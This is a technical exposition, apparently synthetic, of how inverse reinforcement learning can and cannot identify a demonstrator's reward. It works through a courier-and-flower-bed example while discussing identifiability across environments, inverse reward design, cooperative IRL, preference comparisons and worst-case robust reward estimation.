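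Agents obtained 67.0% on average when the network assumed optimal demonstrators and 79.7% when it assumed Boltzmann-rational ones. Learning the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards raised this to 89.5%. A version without known rewards started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards to fit the data, and reached about 86%. Without that starting point, the result was close to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts such a failure, since the network then has no basis for determining whether the demonstrators are seeking the rewards or avoiding them.

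Shah and colleagues were nevertheless cautious, because a neural network plans imperfectly. When the demonstrators were optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the two learned planners scored 86.9% and 86.2%. The researchers concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the demonstrators' biases.

This seems to underrate learning. The exact algorithm had the right model of optimal demonstrators, but its result fell to 8.7% when they also made random mistakes. Across all twelve kinds of demonstrator, it averaged 71.9%, less than either learned planner. However, an agent could do well on this test just by finding the best square and staying there, so even methods with the wrong model often scored highly when the demonstrators made no random mistakes.

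### Beliefs, bounds and experts who are still learning

Economists often deal with mistakes by separating what people want from what they believe. Rawat and Rust, in their 2026 survey, describe people as maximising expected reward given their beliefs about how their actions affect what happens. A courier who cuts across the flowers because it thinks they are hardy is then fully rational. But the observer has to infer both the courier's penalty for damage and its beliefs from its behaviour alone. If the courier believes that a crossing does damage with probability q, and the penalty for damage is c, its 98.4% rate of walking shows only that qc = 5. This fits both a penalty of 5 with damage believed certain and a penalty of 10 with damage believed to have a 50% chance.

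Kim and colleagues do not model the expert's mistakes. They need only a stated limit, ε, on how far each expert falls short of the optimum. If the penalty is c, a courier who cuts falls short by 8.1 − (9 − c) = c − 0.9, so the penalty is at most 0.9 + ε. With a limit of 4.1, the penalty can be anything up to 5, its true value. If a second courier walks and is known to be optimal, the penalty must also be at least 0.9.

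Adding an expert can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied experts can identify the rewards consistent with an optimal expert, even if none of the observed experts is close to optimal. They also construct data on which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small. But the assumed limits on how badly each expert performs have to be correct. If ε were set to 1 for the courier who cuts, the penalty could be at most 1.9, and the set would exclude the right reward. A generous limit is safer but rules out fewer rewards, and judging how badly an expert performs requires some idea of what the expert wants.

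Other experts start badly and improve. Suppose the courier discovers the path after 30 trips and from then on takes it 98.4% of the time. An observer who pools the first 100 trips and applies the Boltzmann-rational model infers a penalty of about 1.7. After 10,000 trips the estimate rises to 4.8, because the early mistakes are a small share of the total.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study this situation in general. They consider learners whose average regret shrinks towards zero and learners whose behaviour approaches that of a Boltzmann-rational expert. For each kind, they either prove guarantees for methods of inferring the reward or show that no guarantee is possible. The courier that never finds the path is neither kind, because its regret stays at 4.1 on every trip.

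## What further evidence can narrow down the reward?

If a delivery is worth 10, a perfect courier who always takes the three-step path shows only that the flower penalty is at least 0.9. Watching the same courier under other conditions can reveal more. If roadworks lengthen the path to eight steps and the courier still takes it, the penalty must be at least 4.22, as calculated earlier. Suppose more roadworks then lengthen the path to 13 steps, and the courier cuts through the flower bed. Taking the path would have been worth 0.9¹² × 10 = 2.82, so the penalty is at most 6.18.

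Other path lengths could narrow this range, but only to between 4.70 and 5.13. A courier with a penalty of 5 walks if the path has nine steps and cuts if it has ten, and no path has a length in between.

An observer who doesn't know the value g of a delivery learns only that the penalty c is between 0.42g and 0.62g. This rules out a negative g, which the three-step path alone allowed, but the scale stays unknown. A delivery worth 20 with a penalty of 10 fits as well as a delivery worth 10 with a penalty of 5. The scale doesn't matter while the courier only weighs flowers against deliveries, but it does once an engineer adds a term whose value is set separately, such as a penalty for using fuel.

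All this assumes that the expert had the same preferences throughout, knew how long each path was, and cared only about flowers and deliveries.

### When are two environments enough?

An expert's mistakes can also reveal the reward's scale, if the expert is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β. With β = 1, the courier walks 98.4% of the time on the three-step path, which gives c − 0.09g = 4.1. On the eight-step path it walks 68.6% of the time, which gives c − 0.42g = 0.78. Solving the two equations gives g = 10 and c = 5.

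Cao and colleagues prove a general version for experts who follow the maximum causal entropy model. One environment leaves the value function V in the formula for the reward unknown. A second environment gives another formula for the same reward, with its own unknown value function. The two must agree for every state and action:

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

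With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')]

can hold for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. The two experts' policies then determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potential shaping. Identification fails if some change to the reward amounts to non-trivial shaping in both environments at once, because neither expert would then react to it.

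This definition is hard to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce it to finding the rank of a matrix. The matrix contains the coefficients of the equations and has nk rows and 2n columns. They prove that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, meaning that the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others has 2n − 1 rows.

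The courier's garden fails this test. It has five states, so the rank would have to be 9, but there are only six possible steps and therefore six rows. Watching couriers with different discount factors shows what remains hidden. For a noisy courier with β = 1, the log odds of cutting are

[R(A to B) − R(A to C)] + γ[R(B to G) − R(C to D)] + γ²[R(staying at G) − R(D to G)]

Under the intended reward, the three brackets are −5, 10 and −10. Three couriers with different discount factors would be enough to determine all three brackets, but no number of couriers could separate the two rewards inside a bracket. The calculation with two path lengths worked only under the assumption that every step except the trampling and the deliveries earns no reward.

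Some rewards cannot be recovered no matter how many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, which changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. If the courier's state includes the weather, adding a bonus for every sunny day does not change the courier's behavior in any environment. The ambiguity would matter only if a later agent could influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition, under which any reward that explains the behavior of two experts produces an optimal policy in a particular third environment.

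Environments that satisfy the condition in theory may still differ too little to be useful. Cao and colleagues point out that estimation errors grow when the equations are nearly redundant. Suppose an observer sees 10,000 trips on the three-step path and 10,000 on a longer one. The standard error of the estimated delivery value is about 0.25 if the longer path has eight steps, but about 1.2 if it has four.

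A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant by watching how one expert's behaviour changes as time runs out. This works if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the reward at the deadline, the expert can reach every state, and its actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. For example, a courier at A with only two steps left can no longer deliver by the path, so walking is worth 0, while cutting is worth 0.9g − c = 4. The noisy courier now cuts 98.2% of the time. Combining this rate with the courier's behaviour when it has plenty of time again gives g = 10 and c = 5.

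### Changing the task instead of the garden

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides the reward into an unknown part that stays the same in every task, such as a driver's courtesy to others, and a known part specific to each task, such as a reward for parking. The human acts optimally for the sum of the two.

An engineer could use this by offering the perfect courier a known bonus b for entering the flower bed. The courier cuts through the bed when b exceeds c − 0.09g. The engineer can find this threshold by halving the range of possible values at each trial. If the range starts as 0 to 20, ten trials locate the threshold to within 0.02. The threshold is 4.1, the same number that a noisy courier's mistakes reveal. A perfect courier can therefore be as informative as a noisy one, as long as it values the bonus at exactly its stated amount.

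Amin and colleagues prove that an agent free to choose its tasks can learn the whole reward to within ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. Their proof uses an environment that few engineers could build for a real person. In every state, the human can either stay forever or leave for a reference state with a reward of 0. Each demonstration shows whether staying is worthwhile in every state at once, and the agent then adjusts the known rewards.

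In the more realistic version, tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short by more than ε, the human counts it as a mistake and demonstrates the right one. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, an oval region in d dimensions, that contains every reward still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws a new, smaller one around what remains. With rewards between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

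2d(d + 1) × log(4√d/ε)

For ε = 0.01, that is about 76 mistakes with two unknown numbers and about 1,570 with ten. Amin and colleagues also prove that some sequences of tasks force any method to make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

The agent may never identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming back, the agent can repeat the one demonstration it has seen, making no more mistakes but learning nothing more. The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, not how bad they are, so each one could be a trampled flower bed. When the human demonstrates single recordings rather than whole policies, Amin and colleagues have the human start from the state where the agent went wrong, because a perfect courier starting at A would never enter the flower bed and so couldn't show the agent what to do there.

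### Treating the written reward as evidence

The engineer usually also has a reward that someone wrote. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as an observation about the intended reward, made in the environment its author had in mind. They assume that an author is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × J(π_written))

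Here π_written is the policy that the written reward produces in the training environment, J is its value under the intended reward, and β measures how good the author is at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(intended reward | written reward) ∝ P(intended reward) × exp(β × J(π_written)) / Z

where Z adds up the same exponential for every reward the author could have written. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out, the method needs to know the range of rewards available to the author and how the agent would behave under each.

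Suppose the courier's author could set the flower penalty to 0 or 5 and chose 0. Before seeing that choice, we consider the two values equally likely to be the intended penalty. Let β be 1.

| Where the author tested the reward | Chance of writing 0 if 0 was intended | Chance of writing 0 if 5 was intended | Probability that 5 was intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden with a flower bed | 71.1% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
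| Garden where B is bare gravel | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a designer tested the reward among flowers and still assigned them a value of 0, the designer probably meant it. If the test took place only on gravel, the 0 is no evidence about flowers, because a different reward for flowers would have produced the same behaviour there.

Z is hard to compute because every alternative reward requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use an approximation. The agent works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert, and runs maximum entropy IRL on them.

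"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5% lava. An agent that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava. Agents using the method drew a sample of rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them, because planning for the average would ignore uncertainty about the reward. These agents entered lava less often than the literal agent. They also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one reading matching grass and the other matching the target.

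In a harder version, the agent had no lava detector, only 50 numerical measurements of each square. When the written reward depended directly on these measurements, the method worked about as well as before. All the agents did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal agent did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements to account for behaviour planned using the labels.

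The researchers chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the experiment does not test how people make mistakes when writing rewards. The error model treats mistakes as independent and serious ones as very unlikely. But Booth and colleagues' participants often made the same conceptual mistake, rating situations instead of considering how rewards add up. An agent using inverse reward design could trust the resulting rewards too much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and that worst-case planning also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the person who wrote the reward follow-up questions will be important.

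*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines this idea with the use of several environments. The reward's author writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method looks for an intended reward that explains them all. For the eight-step path, the author might write a penalty of 20, which correctly makes the courier walk. For the 13-step path, the author might write a penalty of 1, which correctly makes it cut. The penalties differ, but if both led to the right behaviour, the intended penalty is between 4.22 and 6.18.

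### Why a teacher acts differently from an expert

So far the expert has acted as if nobody were learning from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates those probabilities as it watches the human.

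This setup avoids confusion about whose reward the robot should pursue. Someone's morning behaviour may show that they want coffee. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to drink coffee itself. In the game, the robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, so it learns that it should help the human get coffee.

Sharing a reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that staples are worth more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the pair is worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that the two kinds are equally valuable and makes 50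 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

If a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. One of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. The human should make one of each when θ is between these values, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

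Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a robot by demonstration, using a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. One simulated human took the best route, which usually meant going to the most valuable area and staying there. The other chose a route that would help the robot infer the reward, for instance by visiting two valuable areas. Robots that learned from the second human had significantly lower regret. They learned best when they expected a moderate amount of error from the human, because a robot that expects either perfection or random movement would expect the same behavior under many different rewards.

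Teaching can mislead an observer who doesn't expect it. Suppose a courier with a penalty of 5 takes a 30-step path once to show it cares about the flowers. An observer who assumes the courier is making the best delivery it can will infer a penalty of at least 8.53. An agent trained on that penalty will also take 30-step paths, with a regret of 3.53.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human and the robot can agree beforehand on what each action will mean in order to compute the best pair of policies, but they leave open how two independent parties would reach that agreement. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the calculation exponentially faster and relax the assumption that the human is rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the human still teaches and the robot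 interprets the human's behaviour as teaching. However, as Amin and colleagues note, the cooperative game takes place in a single environment, so the robot doesn't learn the parts of the reward that don't matter in that environment.

### What comparisons add to demonstrations

Another option is to show a person two recordings and ask which is better. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as conditions that the reward must satisfy. The table applies some of these conditions to the courier who can't turn back. It also includes leaving the parcel at A, which is worth 0. A person can judge this even if no courier has ever done it.

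| Evidence | What it assumes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The expert always walks | The expert is optimal | c ≥ 0.09g |
| The expert always walks | The expert falls short by at most 1 | c ≥ 0.09g − 1 |
| The expert walks 98.4% of the time | Mistakes follow the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 | c − 0.09g = 4.1 |
| A person prefers delivery through the flowers to no delivery | The answer is correct | c ≤ 0.9g |
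| People give that answer 98.2% of the time | Wrong answers follow the same kind of model | 0.9g − c = 4 |

A demonstration by an optimal expert compares the expert's behaviour with every alternative, but shows only that no alternative is better. A comparison covers just two options, but they can be any two, including ones that no sensible expert would choose. For example, watching a perfect courier take the three-step path never reveals whether trampling the flowers is better or worse than failing to deliver, but asking one question does. If the answer is that trampling is better, and g = 10, the penalty is between 0.9 and 9. The frequencies of walking and of that answer together determine both c and g, without a second garden.

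Comparisons can also separate outcomes that occur together in demonstrations. For example, demonstrations in a single garden could not rule out the perverse reward that penalised leaving the flowers intact. A person can rule it out with a single comparison between a crossing that damaged the flowers and one that didn't.

Potential shaping is harder to detect. It adds the same amount to every endless recording that starts at A, so comparing these recordings cannot reveal it. Comparisons also require someone to think of the right question. A designer who has forgotten about flowers will not ask about them unless a recording happens to show a trampled flower bed.

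### Choosing among the rewards that remain

When no more evidence is available, an engineer can add an assumption. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for rewards that may change over time, which are even more ambiguous because every time step can have its own reward. One method looks for the explanation with the fewest changes in reward. It works backwards from the last step, extending the current period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new period. The paper proves that this method is efficient and always finds the minimum number of changes. The other method looks for a reward that uses as few features as possible, but relies on an approximation.

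Such preferences for simplicity are less ambitious than the one Armstrong and Mindermann criticise, because the researchers have already fixed how the expert plans. They are reasonable if what people want rarely changes, but researchers can't confirm this from the behaviour alone.

Another approach is to average over the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli, in their work on reward centroids, compare this with two other ways of choosing a policy for a new environment. Most IRL methods pick any reward that fits and treat it as the correct one, which Lazzati and Metelli consider too optimistic. Worst-case methods can be too cautious and hard to compute. Averaging is a compromise, and it is easy to do because the agent only has to plan with the centroid, or average, of the rewards, as in Bayesian IRL.

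The average depends on how plausible each reward was beforehand. Even giving equal weight to all rewards within fixed limits can favour some policies. For example, if every flower penalty from 0 to 20 is equally likely, a perfect courier has a 95.5% chance of walking on the three-step path before any demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that make the expert equally likely to demonstrate any policy, and derive formulas for the resulting centroids.

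The rewards still need a limit, because without one the feasible reward set is unbounded and has no average. Suppose the courier has walked on the three-step path and every penalty from 0.9 up to the limit is equally likely. With a limit of 10, the average penalty is 5.45, so the agent cuts when the path has 30 steps. With a limit of 20, the average is 10.45, so it walks. The engineer's choice of limit alone changes the agent's behavior, since the demonstrations are the same in both cases.

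### Planning for the worst remaining reward

Lazzati and Metelli's paper on robustness uses no prior. For each possible choice, the method asks how large the loss would be if the least favourable feasible reward were the true one, and then picks the choice that makes this as small as possible:

minimise over choices x: the maximum over feasible rewards R of loss(R, x)

They call the resulting worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that purpose. Suppose an observer knows that g = 10 and that the penalty is between 4.22 and 6.18. If the path has ten steps, walking is worth 3.87 and cutting is worth between 2.82 and 4.78. Always walking could therefore have a regret of up to 0.91, and always cutting up to 1.05. Cutting 46% of the time reduces the worst case to 0.49. If the path has 30 steps, the same evidence is enough to decide, because cutting is best for every penalty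 in the range and the worst-case regret is zero.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates only how much better someone would consider one policy than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint, so its error is at most half the distance between the two.

In one demonstration, a simulated driver called Alice values the balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm receives six demonstrations and comparisons and must estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Rewards consistent with this evidence put the difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.20, and reports a possible error of up to 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much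 as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the evidence does not establish which policy Alice prefers. A conventional method would have given a single number without revealing this.

If the task is to return a reward function, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set. It can be close to every candidate without being a candidate itself, just as the center of a ring is not on the ring.

Both the estimate and the error bound assume that the true reward is in the feasible set, so errors in the behavioural model can make them wrong. If an observer assumes that the courier who never noticed the path acted optimally, cutting is the best choice under every remaining reward. The method then reports a worst-case regret of zero, although the actual regret is 4.1.
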